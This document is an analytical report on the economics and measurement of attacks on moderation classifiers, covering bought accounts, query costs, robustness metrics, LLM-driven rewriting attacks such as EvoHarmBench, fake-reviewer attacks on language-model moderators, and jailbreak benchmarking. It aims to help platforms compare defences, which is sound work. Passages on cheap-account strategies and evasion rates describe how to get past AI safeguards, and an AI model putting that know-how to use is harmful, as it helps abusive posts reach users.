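| One verification for a Meta account | 2024–25 | $0.08 on average |
| One verification for X or Instagram | 2024–25 | $0.10 on average |
| One verification for WhatsApp | 2024–25 | $1.02 on average |
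| Ready-made account on one of five large platforms | 2024 | $157, median asking price |

The last row comes from *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024), which found 38,253 accounts advertised on 11 marketplaces. Their asking prices totalled more than $64 million, or about $1,700 per account, so a minority of very expensive accounts must raise the average far above the median.

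The 8 cents in the table is the price of a single text-message verification for Facebook, averaged over the sellers' available stock, according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*. The buyer still has to create the account, so this price isn't comparable with the earlier one of about a dollar for a verified account. The closest equivalent in the older data is the 10 to 25 cents that sellers advertised for one phone verification in 2012–13, so the price has fallen by much less than the difference between a dollar and 8 cents.

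The price of a verification varies widely by country. It averaged $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo identification, but only $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom. These differences matter less for moderation because someone can register a Facebook account in a cheap country and use it to post about another.

Failed purchases can raise the real price above the advertised one. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. If the first seller gave no refunds, an 8-cent verification would really cost 8 / 0.21, or about 38 cents. Twitter had a larger effect in 2013, when it used the research by Thomas and colleagues to disable 95% of the accounts that the 27 sellers had registered. Advertised prices barely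 changed, but 90% of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards were already suspended. At the median price, a working account then cost about 40 cents instead of 4, unless the seller replaced the suspended ones.

### From flags to dollars

The results of one experiment by Debenedetti and colleagues can be converted into a sum of money. They attacked a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had confidently labelled as not safe for work. To get past the detector with alterations of a given size, the RayS attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. A redesigned version of RayS needed 311 queries, of which 79 were flagged. The redesigned version therefore made 38% more queries but had fewer than half as many flagged.

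The detector's owner didn't penalise anyone for these queries, since customers are expected to submit sexual images. The researchers calculated how many accounts each attack would use on a platform with rules like Meta's, where an attacker changes accounts after seven flags. The original attack would use 25 accounts per image and the redesigned one would use 12. The table shows what both would cost at three of the rates above.

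| Price of an account | Original, 25 accounts | Redesigned, 12 accounts | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.08, one Meta verification | $2.00 | $0.96 | $1.04 |
| $0.38, the same if only 21% work | $9.52 | $4.57 | $4.95 |
| $157, median ready-made account | $3,925 | $1,884 | $2,041 |

The number of flags is the same in every row, but the cost of an evasion varies by a factor of almost 2,000. An attacker who only needs to be able to upload can use the cheapest accounts. An attacker who wants an established audience needs an account like those in the last row, but could test the alterations from cheap accounts first and publish only the finished version from the valuable one. The cost would then be close to that at the top of the table, plus a small risk to the valuable account.

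Cheap accounts also weaken the case for sending more harmless posts to get fewer flags. At seven flags per account, the redesigned HopSkipJump would need 49 fewer accounts per image, saving about $4 at 8 cents per account. But its 88 accounts would have to send more than a million images between them, which would take over five days at 2,400 posts per account per day.

A platform can make flags more expensive for attackers by penalising accounts after fewer of them. If one flag were enough to lose an account, the two attacks on the image detector would use 172 and 79 accounts. But the classifier also flags harmless posts. In the invented example with 10,000 posts, a threshold of 0.7 flags 50 harmless ones, so up to 50 innocent people could lose their accounts, and many of them would value theirs at far more than 8 cents.

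These prices can also be used to estimate the cost of XARELLO's adaptation phase. If an attacker ran it on a live platform that returned scores, used the full 1.6 million queries and had a third of them flagged, it would take about 76,000 accounts at seven flags per account, or $6,100 in verifications. XARELLO would then need about one account per false claim, compared with about 48 per success for BERT-ATTACK, saving roughly $3.70 per claim. The attacker would have to post about 1,600 claims against the same classifier to recover the $6,100.

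### Labour, computing and delay

The 8 cents exclude the work of setting up and running an account. At an assumed wage of $15 an hour, five minutes of work costs $1.25, as much as 15 verifications. Automation lowers this cost but requires equipment. In July 2026 the security company Human Security estimated that someone could run a phone farm, a collection of devices controlled by one operator, for $2,790 a month, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem*. The company had bought and dismantled such a kit. It found that AI now writes the automation scripts and can hold hundreds of conversations at once, which used to require programmers and large teams. An operation that sends 100,000 posts a month would pay under 3 cents per post for the phone farm.

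Skilled labour is harder to price. The best records of it come from tests of safeguard classifiers, which screen a chatbot's conversations for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of Anthropic's system. No one found a single method that drew detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past the first model's safeguards and more than 7 hours for the second's.

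At an assumed $100 an hour, 7 hours of expert work costs $700, the same as 8,750 verifications at 8 cents each. Against a well-defended classifier, the expert's time may cost far more than the accounts. The 3,000 hours are harder to convert into a cost because they combine the work of many people, some of whom presumably tried the same ideas, and because the search failed, so we don't know how long success would take. Both results concern a method that works on many different requests. Such a method is much harder to find than a disguise for one post, but it needs little further labour once someone has found it.

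An attacker can avoid querying the platform during the search by using a private substitute classifier and submitting only the finished versions. The search then produces no flags, and the attacker pays for it in hardware or rented computing. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that such attacks succeed less often because they aren't fitted to the platform's classifier. Training the substitute on that classifier's verdicts would improve the fit, but requires submitting rule-breaking examples that the platform can flag.

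Delay hurts an attacker whose post loses value with time. Someone spreading a rumour about an election gains nothing from a disguise that is ready a week after the vote, while an advertiser of counterfeit watches can wait. Against the election rumour, a limit on posts per day may be a stronger defence than a penalty that costs 8 cents to escape.

### The cheapest attack, and attacks that pay

Researchers defined attack cost in other ways long before anyone counted flags. Lowd and Meek's 2005 paper gives the attacker a cost function *a*(*x*), which measures how unsatisfactory a message *x* is compared with the one the attacker wants to send. A classifier's minimal adversarial cost is the lowest *a*(*x*) among all the messages it passes. If each changed word costs 1 and the attacker must change at least six words to get past the classifier, the minimal adversarial cost is 6.

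This number measures the damage to the message but not the effort of finding the disguise. Lowd and Meek asked separately whether an attacker could find a disguise that does the minimum damage, or comes within a fixed factor of it, with a manageable number of queries. They proved that for simple filters that look at which words are present, an attacker can always find a disguise that does at most twice the minimum damage. A classifier can thus be weak because a disguise that does little damage may exist, or because an attacker may be able to find one quickly.

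In the early 2000s, the computer security researcher Stuart Schechter defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost, to anyone, of finding and exploiting a weakness in it. He suggested measuring this with a market, in which the system's owner offers a reward for a new weakness and raises the reward until someone claims it. Participants include their labour, computing and time in the price they accept, so nobody has to list these separately. The method works less well for moderation, because the reward measures the cost of the first break. A platform also needs to know the cost of the thousandth disguised post, which may be far lower once the weakness is known.

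Neither definition considers what the attacker gains. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) studied classifiers for tabular data, such as those that detect fraudulent payments. They note that research on images had largely replaced attack costs with limits on how visible a change may be. Such limits don't suit payment fraud, because a fraudster who raises the amount from $200 to $2,000 makes a conspicuous change but gains more if the payment goes through.

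Kireev and colleagues define two kinds of attacker. The cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget *ε* and attacks whenever some alteration changes the verdict for no more than that amount. The utility-bounded attacker compares cost with gain. The utility of an altered example *x*\* made from an original *x* is

*u*(*x*\*) = *g*(*x*\*) − *c*(*x*, *x*\*),

where *g* is the gain if the attack succeeds and *c* is the cost of the alteration. The attacker goes ahead only if *u* is at least some minimum profit *τ*. When the gain doesn't depend on how the attacker alters the example, this is the same as giving each example its own budget of *g* − *τ*.

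Suppose a classifier makes every evasion cost $2. Of 100 rule-breaking posts, 99 are advertisements worth 50 cents each to their posters, and one is a scam worth $200. With *τ* at zero, only the scammer goes ahead. The classifier has deterred 99% of the attacks but only about 20% of the attackers' potential gains. Kireev and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments. Training a classifier against attackers with a fixed budget for every example could make it less robust against attackers who value some examples more than others. Training that took the gains into account protected it fairly well against both.

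They required only that the alteration be feasible, not that the altered example keep its correct label. A moderation test can instead account for meaning in the attacker's gain, since a post that nobody understands doesn't benefit its author. It can also include penalties as an expected loss. For example, a 20% chance of losing a $157 account reduces the utility of an attack by about $31.

A platform knows neither an attacker's gains nor their costs. It can estimate the gains from scams and advertisements, but hardly those from harassment or political propaganda, where attackers may be willing to lose money. For those, it is more useful to assume a fixed budget. Kireev and colleagues argue that a defender needs only a lower bound on costs, because a classifier that withstands attackers with those costs will also withstand attackers with higher ones. For accounts, that bound is the lowest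 price any capable attacker can get, which is much closer to 8 cents than to $157.

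## Turning success and cost into one robustness number

A platform replacing its moderation classifier may have to choose between two candidates. Attack tests give a success rate, a query count and perhaps a price for attacks on each one, and the candidate that does better on one measure may do worse on another. A robustness number combines these measures into a single figure for how well a classifier resists a stated attacker with a stated budget. Researchers have proposed several such figures, and which classifier looks better can depend on the figure used.

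### What the number has to specify

A success rate means little without the number of attempts behind it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2023 comparison of two ways to make the chatbot Llama 2 answer harmful requests. The reported success rates were 89% and 31%. With the first method, the testers generated 392 answers to each request and picked the most harmful-looking one, but with the second they generated only one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

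Changing the budget can reverse a ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared an attack that keeps rewording a request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. The rewording attack led by 32 percentage points when it could collect up to 25 answers and the story attack only one. With a limit of five answers each, the rewording attack fell 50 points behind. The researchers had also cut the rewording attack from five parallel searches to one, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal. The tester also has to state what kind of feedback the attacker receives, since scores help an attacker more than verdicts do.

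Two classifiers being compared need the same false positive rate, since either could become harder to evade by flagging more of everything. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested three detectors of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to hijack a chatbot. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless test prompts, then tried other kinds of attack without changing the threshold. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of the attacks, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. A robustness number therefore applies only to the kind of attack used to measure it.

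The number should count only posts that keep their meaning, so it also depends on who or what checks whether they do. Tests of chatbots have a similar problem in deciding whether an answer is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong. The attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but only 2.7% of the time when a language model judged the content. One chatbot merely translated the request back into English in 31 of 50 answers.

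A judge can distort a comparison between two systems even if it is equally accurate for both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which an attack succeeds half the time against each of two chatbots, and the judge labels about 80% of the answers from each correctly. The measured success rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to miss successful attacks on one chatbot and count failed attacks on the other as successes.

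Finally, the number has to cover every post the attacker tried, including the failures. It also has to be useful for making a decision. A success rate after 1,000 queries is of little use to a platform that blocks an account after 20.

### Five measures on ten posts

Suppose a platform tests classifiers A and B on the same ten rule-breaking posts. Both catch all ten posts when unedited, and both wrongly flag 1% of harmless posts. The attacker sees only the verdicts and may send up to 50 queries per post. A person confirms that every version that passes keeps the original meaning. The invented results below give the number of queries up to the first successful evasion. A dash means all 50 queries failed.

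| Post | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Classifier B | 31 | 14 | – | 22 | 40 | 19 | 27 | 36 | 44 | – |

The *success rate at a fixed budget* is the share of posts that get past the classifier within that budget. With a budget of 50 queries, it is 50% against A and 80% against B.

The *median cost to first success* is the number of queries by which half of all attempted posts have got through. It is 9 for A and 31 for B. If one fewer post had got past A, its median would be unknown.

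The *cost per successful evasion* is the attacker's total cost, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. Against A, the successful attempts took 29 queries in total and the failures took 250, so the result is 279 / 5, or 55.8 queries per success. Against B, it is 333 / 8, or 41.6.

The *area under the success curve* is the average success rate over all budgets from 1 to 50 queries. It is 0.45 for A and 0.35 for B, and a lower value means a more robust classifier.

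The *break-even reward* is the smallest payment per published post that would cover the attacker's costs. It differs from the cost per successful evasion because the attacker may give up on a post early. If *F*(*b*) is the share of posts that get through within *b* queries, *N*(*b*) is the average number of queries per post when the attacker gives up after *b*, and *c* is the price of a query, then

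break-even reward = the minimum over *b* of *c* × *N*(*b*) / *F*(*b*).

Against A, the attacker does best by giving up after 9 queries, which gives five successes for 74 queries. At 10 cents per query, each success costs $1.48. Against B, the best cutoff is 44 queries, which gives eight successes for 321 queries, or $4.01 each.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
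| Success rate within 50 queries | 50% | 80% | A |
| Median queries to first success | 9 | 31 | B |
| Queries per successful evasion | 55.8 | 41.6 | A |
| Area under the success curve | 0.45 | 0.35 | B |
| Break-even reward | $1.48 | $4.01 | B |

Classifier A lets half the posts through almost immediately and blocks the rest for the whole test. Classifier B blocks every post at first but eventually lets most of them through. A platform that can shut attackers out after ten queries should choose B, since no post gets past it that quickly. If attackers can use all 50 queries, A blocks more posts.

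A's cost per successful evasion is high only because the attacker wastes 250 queries on five posts that never pass. An attacker motivated by money would soon notice that attempts against A succeed within nine queries or not at all, and would give up after nine. The break-even reward accounts for this, so it is the better measure for spam and scams, though not for harassment, where the attacker's gain has no clear monetary value.

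The measures disagree because the two success curves cross. More posts have got past A up to query 30, the totals are equal from 31 to 35, and more have got past B from 36 onwards. If one classifier had let through fewer posts at every budget, and a query cost the same against both, all five measures would have favoured it, because an attacker would have had fewer successes and used more queries per post wherever they gave up.

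### Unfinished attempts and very hard posts

The attacker averaged 27.9 queries per post against A, but this figure mixes five quick successes with five attempts that the budget cut short. A tester can separate these by recording two values for each post, as *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) does for chatbots that users pressure to change a correct answer. It records the round in which the chatbot first changes its answer, and whether that happened before the test ended.

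With these two values, the tester can draw a survival curve, which shows the share of posts still blocked after each query. For A, the curve falls from 100% to 50% by query 9 and stays there until it ends at query 50. The unfinished attempts count as blocked up to that point.

Removing the budget wouldn't make the average reliable. Suppose the other five posts would get past A after 60, 80, 120, 400 and 20,000 queries. The mean over all ten would be about 2,070 queries, but only 77 without the last post. The median would be 9 in either case. If one post could never get through, the mean wouldn't be finite.

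The cost per success has a similar problem when nothing succeeds. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026), testers spent about 32 hours on one way of attacking an anonymised dataset and had no hits, so they reported the hours per hit as "not defined". Over the whole test, they spent 2.0 hours per hit, or 3.0 including planning.

The area under the curve avoids both problems because it stops at the budget. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, used it to measure how soon an attacker could get AI agents to help with illicit tasks. Their attacker tried up to ten plans per task, and they treated tasks without a success as censored at that limit. They added up the share of tasks in which the attacker had succeeded by the first plan, by the second, and so on up to the tenth. The same sum for classifier A is 22.6, and dividing it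 by the 50 queries gives the 0.45 in the table. Talokar and colleagues recommend the measure for comparing systems that end with similar success rates but take different numbers of attempts to break. The five models they tested ranked in the same order at every limit on the number of plans, so a simple success rate would have given the same ranking.

The tester still has to choose where the curve ends. If the test of A and B ran to 100 queries and no more posts got through, the areas would be 0.48 for A and 0.58 for B, and A would become the more robust classifier. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) divides the area by the width of the budget range, so the result can be read as an average success rate. This makes the number easier to understand, but areas over different ranges still aren't comparable.

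### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

All of these measures depend on the attack program, and a better one might succeed where it failed. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, therefore treat the result of an attack as an upper bound on robustness. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no allowed change can fool the classifier. Such proofs usually cover only small changes to particular examples and don't extend to posts outside the test.

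The upper bound holds only if the altered posts counted as successes still break the rules. If a meaning check accepts posts that don't, the classifier may be more robust than the test suggests. Sampling error can also make the robustness estimate too high or too low.

A tester can tighten the bound by using several attacks and keeping the best result for each post. Suppose a second attack gets posts 4 to 8 past classifier A. Each attack alone has a success rate of 50%, but together they get eight of the ten posts through. Reporting only the attack with the best average would hide this, and Carlini and colleagues warn against it. However, the combined attacker may need up to 100 queries, so its 80% success rate doesn't apply to a budget of 50 queries.

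In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of attacks on image classifiers, giving each the same query limit. For each image, they recorded the smallest change that let any attack succeed, and combined these results into the curve of a hypothetical best attack. They then compared each attack's curve with this one. Only a few came close, and different implementations of the same attack could give quite different results. In the 2025 version, Cinà and colleagues suggest testing new defences with attacks other than the usual ones, to avoid overly optimistic results.

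*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check for attacks that are too weak. The tester modifies the defence so that it is certain to have adversarial examples, then runs the same attack on the modified version. If the attack finds none, its failure against the original defence is not good evidence of robustness.

### Thirteen classifiers and three attackers

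The EvoHarmBench results show how much a robustness number can depend on the attacker. Jian and colleagues tested seven leading language models and six small ones against an attacker that refined one rewriting strategy for each cluster of similar posts. The attacker didn't see scores, but it received the classifier's written reason for each verdict, which is more than most platforms give a user.

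A strategy's score was the average of *b* × *c* across the cluster. Here *b* is 1 if a rewritten post passed and 0 if it didn't, and *c* is a rating from 0 to 1 of how recognisable the harmful intent still was. For the published success rate, a post counted as a success if it passed and *c* was at least 0.5.

The researchers also submitted the same 5,002 posts without rewriting them, under the same moderation instructions. Users had already disguised these posts, so the classifiers missed many even in this static test. The last column below, calculated from the other two, gives the minimum share of initially caught posts that got through after rewriting. It assumes that every post missed in the static test is also among the final successes.

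| Classifier | Missed without rewriting | Success after 12 rounds | Caught posts that later got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | at least 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | at least 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | at least 57% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | at least 72% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | at least 76% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | at least 76% |
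| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | at least 80% |

Across the seven models, the average rose from 38.4% to 80.3%. A platform relying on the static test would prefer GPT-5.5 to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did worse by more than five percentage points, but after 12 rounds there was no real difference between them. For some clusters, the static test showed no weakness at all. In one cluster, whose posts directed readers to social media contacts, the seven models caught every unaltered post, but 94.2% of the posts got through after rewriting.

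In the main experiment, the language model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp carried out the attack by rewriting the posts, judging whether the intent had survived and revising the strategies. Jian and colleagues then repeated the attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro with other models in that role. The success rate was 73.0% with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.29% with GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 did badly partly because it often didn't try to disguise the post. For 79.49% of the requests, it refused, produced a harmless text or returned a warning. Another 8.22% of the posts were blocked or lost their original intent, so about 60% of the posts it did try to disguise succeeded, though these may have been the milder ones. The driver also judged whether the harmful intent had survived, so part of the gap between the three results could come from differences in how strict the judging was.

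Gemini missed 37.1% of the posts when nobody rewrote them, so an attacker would have succeeded three times as often by submitting them unchanged as by using GPT-5.5 to rewrite them. A tester who saw only the 12.29% might conclude that Gemini blocks nearly nine in ten disguised posts. Even the 73.0% is an upper bound on its robustness in this test, since a fourth driver might do better.

Jian and colleagues also took 1,000 final rewrites made against each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and submitted them unchanged to the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% succeeded. These rates are roughly 14 to 21 percentage points higher than the classifiers' miss rates in the static test, so an attacker could evade a classifier considerably more often without sending it any practice queries.

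The results varied little when the researchers repeated the attack. On 20 clusters, the standard deviation over three runs was at most 0.8 percentage points for each of three small models. The choice of posts made a bigger difference. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had success rates of 82% to 83% on those 20 clusters but 90.6% on the full set.

### Accuracy and robustness under false feedback

Two classifiers can be equally accurate on ordinary posts but differ greatly under attack. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, tested this in a setting where human reviewers comment on a language model's verdict and the model then decides again. The attacker uses a fake reviewer's comment to argue for the wrong label. The comment may only contradict the verdict, or it may add a false explanation, cite a distorted rule about what counts as hateful, or combine the rule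 with the explanation.

The table shows accuracy on a collection of social media posts called SBIC, before and after each kind of comment.

| Classifier | Before | Contradiction | Explanation | Rule | Rule and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9% | 80.5% | 71.3% | 72.2% | 63.4% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 84.8% | 64.7% | 60.7% | 43.7% | 51.6% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3% | 74.2% | 47.0% | 67.3% | 45.1% |
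| Claude-4.5 | 85.6% | 41.8% | 49.1% | 38.3% | 37.6% |

Before the attacks, the accuracies of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5 were less than one percentage point apart. Under the attack that was most effective against each, GPT-5.1 lost 24.5% of its original accuracy and Gemini-2.5 lost 48.5%. Claude-4.5 had the highest accuracy of the four models before the attacks and the lowest after the strongest one. The ranking also depends on the attack. Gemma4-E4B was more robust than Gemini-2.5 to a plain contradiction, but much less robust to a false explanation.

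These figures show that a platform can't infer robustness from accuracy, and that testing with only one kind of attack can lead it to choose the wrong classifier. They don't measure how well the models resist reworded posts, because an ordinary author can't write reviewers' comments.

Lu and colleagues tested attacks in both directions. *Whitewashing* presents a hateful post as a joke or a quotation so that the model passes it, while *smearing* presents a harmless post as coded abuse so that the model flags it. Smearing was usually more effective. On another dataset, the combined attack reduced four models' accuracy by an average of 69.7% on harmless posts and 23.1% on hateful posts. Llama-3.1-8B, however, was more vulnerable to whitewashing. A robustness number based only on rule-breaking posts that get through would not measure attempts to have an opponent's posts removed.

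One of the defences added a second comment that supported the model's original verdict. Under the combined attack, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SBIC from 22.3% to 53.7%, but the model was now flagging almost everything. It labelled 99.8% of hateful posts correctly and only 7.6% of harmless ones.

Teaching a model to ignore reviewers would also remove the benefit of their correct comments. When the comments argued for the correct label, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 97.3%. A platform therefore needs to measure both how a model responds to honest comments and how well it resists false ones.

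### Arguments for and against a single number

A platform can use only one classifier for a given job, so it has to rank the candidates. A single robustness number lets it do that, set a minimum standard and check whether an update has made a classifier less robust. If the platform chooses the measure before the test, nobody can pick a favourable one afterwards. Otherwise, in the invented example, the maker of classifier A could truthfully advertise that 50% of posts got through, compared with 80% for B, and the maker of B could advertise that an attacker has to spend $4.01 per post, compared with $1.48 for A.

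Talokar and colleagues add that a plain success rate ignores the resources an attack used, while separate comparisons at many budgets are hard to interpret. This is a good reason to include resources in the number, but a combined figure can hide the most important part of the result. Readers can't tell from the areas of 0.45 and 0.35 that B blocked every post for the first 13 queries.

The posts may also differ in how much harm they do. If post 3 is a death threat and the other nine advertise counterfeit watches, a platform would probably prefer B, which never let post 3 through. All five measures treat the ten posts as equal. Weighting the posts by harm would fix this, but someone would have to choose the weights.

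Developers can also optimise for a published number. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can adapt to the attack used in its training, so testing it with the same attack probably overestimates its robustness. A benchmark that keeps the same attacker for years makes such overestimates more likely.

Numbers from different studies are rarely comparable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety tests for language models, doesn't compare published success rates for attacks over several messages, because the studies differ in their requests, message limits, judges and stopping rules. Chouldechova and colleagues would compare two systems' success rates only if both rates accurately measure the same thing. They also point out that many attack exercises are meant to find unknown weaknesses, which doesn't require a success rate.

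These objections rule out a universal robustness score, but they are weaker when one tester runs the same attacks on two classifiers at the same false positive rate. For that comparison, the success rate at the platform's own query limit is the best default. It is easy to understand, doesn't require a price for each query, and shows how many posts would get through. For spam and scams, the break-even reward is more informative if the platform has a reasonable estimate of the attacker's costs.

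### What to report beside the number

The most useful addition to the single number is the full curve of attack success against budget, which shows whether two classifiers' curves cross. Carlini and colleagues also recommend checking that more effort wouldn't have helped the attacker. For a query budget, this means doubling it for a sample of posts. If many more get through, the original budget was too small to show what the attack can do.

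The other details depend on the test, but those for classifier A might look like this.

| What to report | Example for classifier A |
|---|---|
| Attacker and feedback | One rewriting program that sees verdicts only |
| Budget | 50 queries per post, with no practice beforehand |
| False positive rate | 1%, with the source and number of harmless posts |
| Successes | 5 of 10 |
| Failures | 5 stopped by the budget, none because the attacker ran out of ideas |
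| Meaning check | One human reader, with error rates from a second reader |
| Cost | 279 queries, 274 of them flagged |
| Results by type of post | Separate rates for threats, scams and advertisements |

The number also needs a margin of error. With 5 successes in 10 posts, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 24% to 76%, and with 8 in 10, from about 49% to 94%. Ten posts are too few to choose between A and B. With 400 posts, the margin around 50% shrinks to about 5 percentage points either way, although it would be wider if many of the posts were near-copies of each other.

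A platform should also know how badly its classifier misjudged the posts that got through. If they scored just under the threshold, a slightly lower threshold would catch many of them. Biswas measured this as the average of 1 − *p* over all missed attacks, where *p* is the detector's estimated probability that a text is an attack. This average was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and kind of attack with enough misses to measure. The detectors had given these attacks scores close to zero, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also have flagged many harmless texts.

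## Why a frozen classifier can understate a live defence

After its adaptation phase, XARELLO needed only 7.4 queries per text to attack BERT on fact checking, while BERT-ATTACK needed 146.7. But XARELLO had adapted to the same frozen classifier that it then attacked, and the 7.4 queries exclude those it made during adaptation. These two numbers alone could therefore lead a platform to overestimate how quickly an experienced attacker can get past its classifier.

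The argument that such a test understates a live defence rests on three claims:

1. A trained attacker spends a large number of queries learning the weaknesses of one particular victim.
2. A live defence restricts those queries, or changes the classifier before the attacker has recovered their cost.
3. After a change, part of what the attacker learned no longer works.

If all three are true, a test that freezes the victim and reports only the attack phase makes evasion look easier than it would be on a real platform. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledged that XARELLO's usefulness in practice depends on how often platforms update their models. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, they went further and wrote that the adaptation phase "might not be possible if the victim is updated frequently". They didn't quantify either point, but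 XARELLO's published settings allow a rough calculation.

### What the adaptation phase costs

For fact checking, XARELLO practised on 3,200 texts for 20 epochs. In each epoch it made five attempts at every text, with between one and five replacements per attempt, so it sent 5 to 25 queries per text. That gives

3,200 × 5 × 20 = 320,000 queries at the least, and

3,200 × 25 × 20 = 1,600,000 queries at the most.

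These totals follow from the settings, and the paper does not report them. XARELLO could have reached the lower one only if its first replacement had worked every time from the start. It began at close to 25 queries per text and improved from there, so the true total must be higher than 320,000. The researchers also tested the attacker on 400 other texts after each epoch to choose the best version, which adds 40,000 to 200,000 queries that the calculations below leave out.

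In the attack phase, XARELLO uses about 139 fewer queries per text than BERT-ATTACK. It therefore has to attack about 2,300 texts to make up for 320,000 training queries, and about 11,500 to make up for 1.6 million.

These numbers depend heavily on which other attack the attacker could have used. BERT-ATTACK is an old method and fails on 23% of the texts. The untrained version of XARELLO is a better comparison for the value of learning, because it uses the same search procedure. TREPAT-simple needs no training and few queries. The table compares all three by how many queries they need per changed verdict. XARELLO needs about 7.5.

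| Alternative to a trained XARELLO | Queries per changed verdict | Changed verdicts needed to repay the training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 191 | 1,700 to 8,700 |
| XARELLO without adaptation | 86 | 4,100 to 20,400 |
| TREPAT-simple, at most 50 queries per text | 39 | 10,000 to 50,200 |

As untrained attacks improve, an attacker has to use a trained one on more texts before the training is worthwhile. TREPAT-simple alters the text more than XARELLO, with an average semantic similarity of 0.73 against 0.80, so the last row doesn't compare equal results. Still, someone with a few hundred false claims to post would have no reason to train XARELLO.

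Newer attackers can learn with far fewer queries. The attacker in EvoHarmBench worked on 5,002 posts for 12 rounds. If it rewrote every post in every round, it sent about 60,000 queries, less than a fifth of XARELLO's minimum. It developed 229 written strategies in the process, an average of about 260 queries per strategy. Someone who posts only one kind of material needs only one strategy. XARELLO needs an enormous number of queries to train, but not all trained attackers do.

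### Paying again after every update

An update to the classifier can make the attacker repeat some of the training. Suppose that the attacker alters *n* posts between two updates, that full training takes *A* queries, and that each attack afterwards takes *q*. Let *r* be the share of the learning that survives an update, so that the attacker has to spend (1 − *r*)*A* queries to get back to its former level. Then

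cost per post = (1 − *r*) × *A* / *n* + *q*.

This simple model is illustrative and does not come from the literature. With *A* = 320,000, *n* = 1,000 and *q* = 7.4, if an update makes all the learning useless (*r* = 0), the attacker needs 320 + 7.4, or about 327, queries per post. If 90% of the learning survives, the attacker needs 32 + 7.4, or about 39. The table gives the results for other values.

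| Posts between updates | Nothing survives (*r* = 0) | Half survives (*r* = 0.5) | 90% survives (*r* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,207 | 1,607 | 327 |
| 1,000 | 327 | 167 | 39 |
| 10,000 | 39 | 23 | 11 |

Every figure in the table is higher than 7.4, which supports the argument that the frozen test understates the cost. The size of the error depends on *r* and ranges from less than a factor of two to a factor of several hundred. Przybyła and colleagues never changed the victim between training and attack, so their experiments can't show what *r* is.

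Nobody would use as many queries as the largest figures in the table, because an attacker who would need 327 queries per post with XARELLO can use BERT-ATTACK, which needs 147. Updating the classifier more often can't raise the number of queries an attacker needs above that of the best attack that requires no training. The 7.4 queries can thus understate the number needed by a factor of 20 at most if the alternative is BERT-ATTACK. If the alternative is TREPAT-simple and the measure is queries per changed verdict, the factor is only about 5. Frequent updates remove the advantage of experience, but attacks that don't rely on it remain as effective as before unless the new classifier is also harder to evade.

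With 1,000 posts between classifier updates, retraining XARELLO costs less than switching to BERT-ATTACK only if enough of what XARELLO has learned carries over after each update. At least 57% must carry over at the lowest training cost, and at least 91% at the highest.

The attacker in this model is less flexible than a real one would be. XARELLO's progress slowed towards the end of its 20 epochs, so an attacker who expects an update soon could stop training earlier and accept a higher *q*. If five epochs at the lowest query count (80,000 in total) produced an attacker that needed a hypothetical 20 queries per post, attacking 1,000 posts would take 80 + 20 = 100 queries per post. That is less than a third of 327, even though the training is useless after the update.

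An attacker could also keep using the outdated version without retraining it. That version would probably need more queries than before, but using it may still take less work than starting again. Without training, XARELLO needed 74.1 queries per text, which gives a rough idea of how badly the outdated version could do. The outdated version could do even worse if it kept trying edits that the new classifier had learned to catch.

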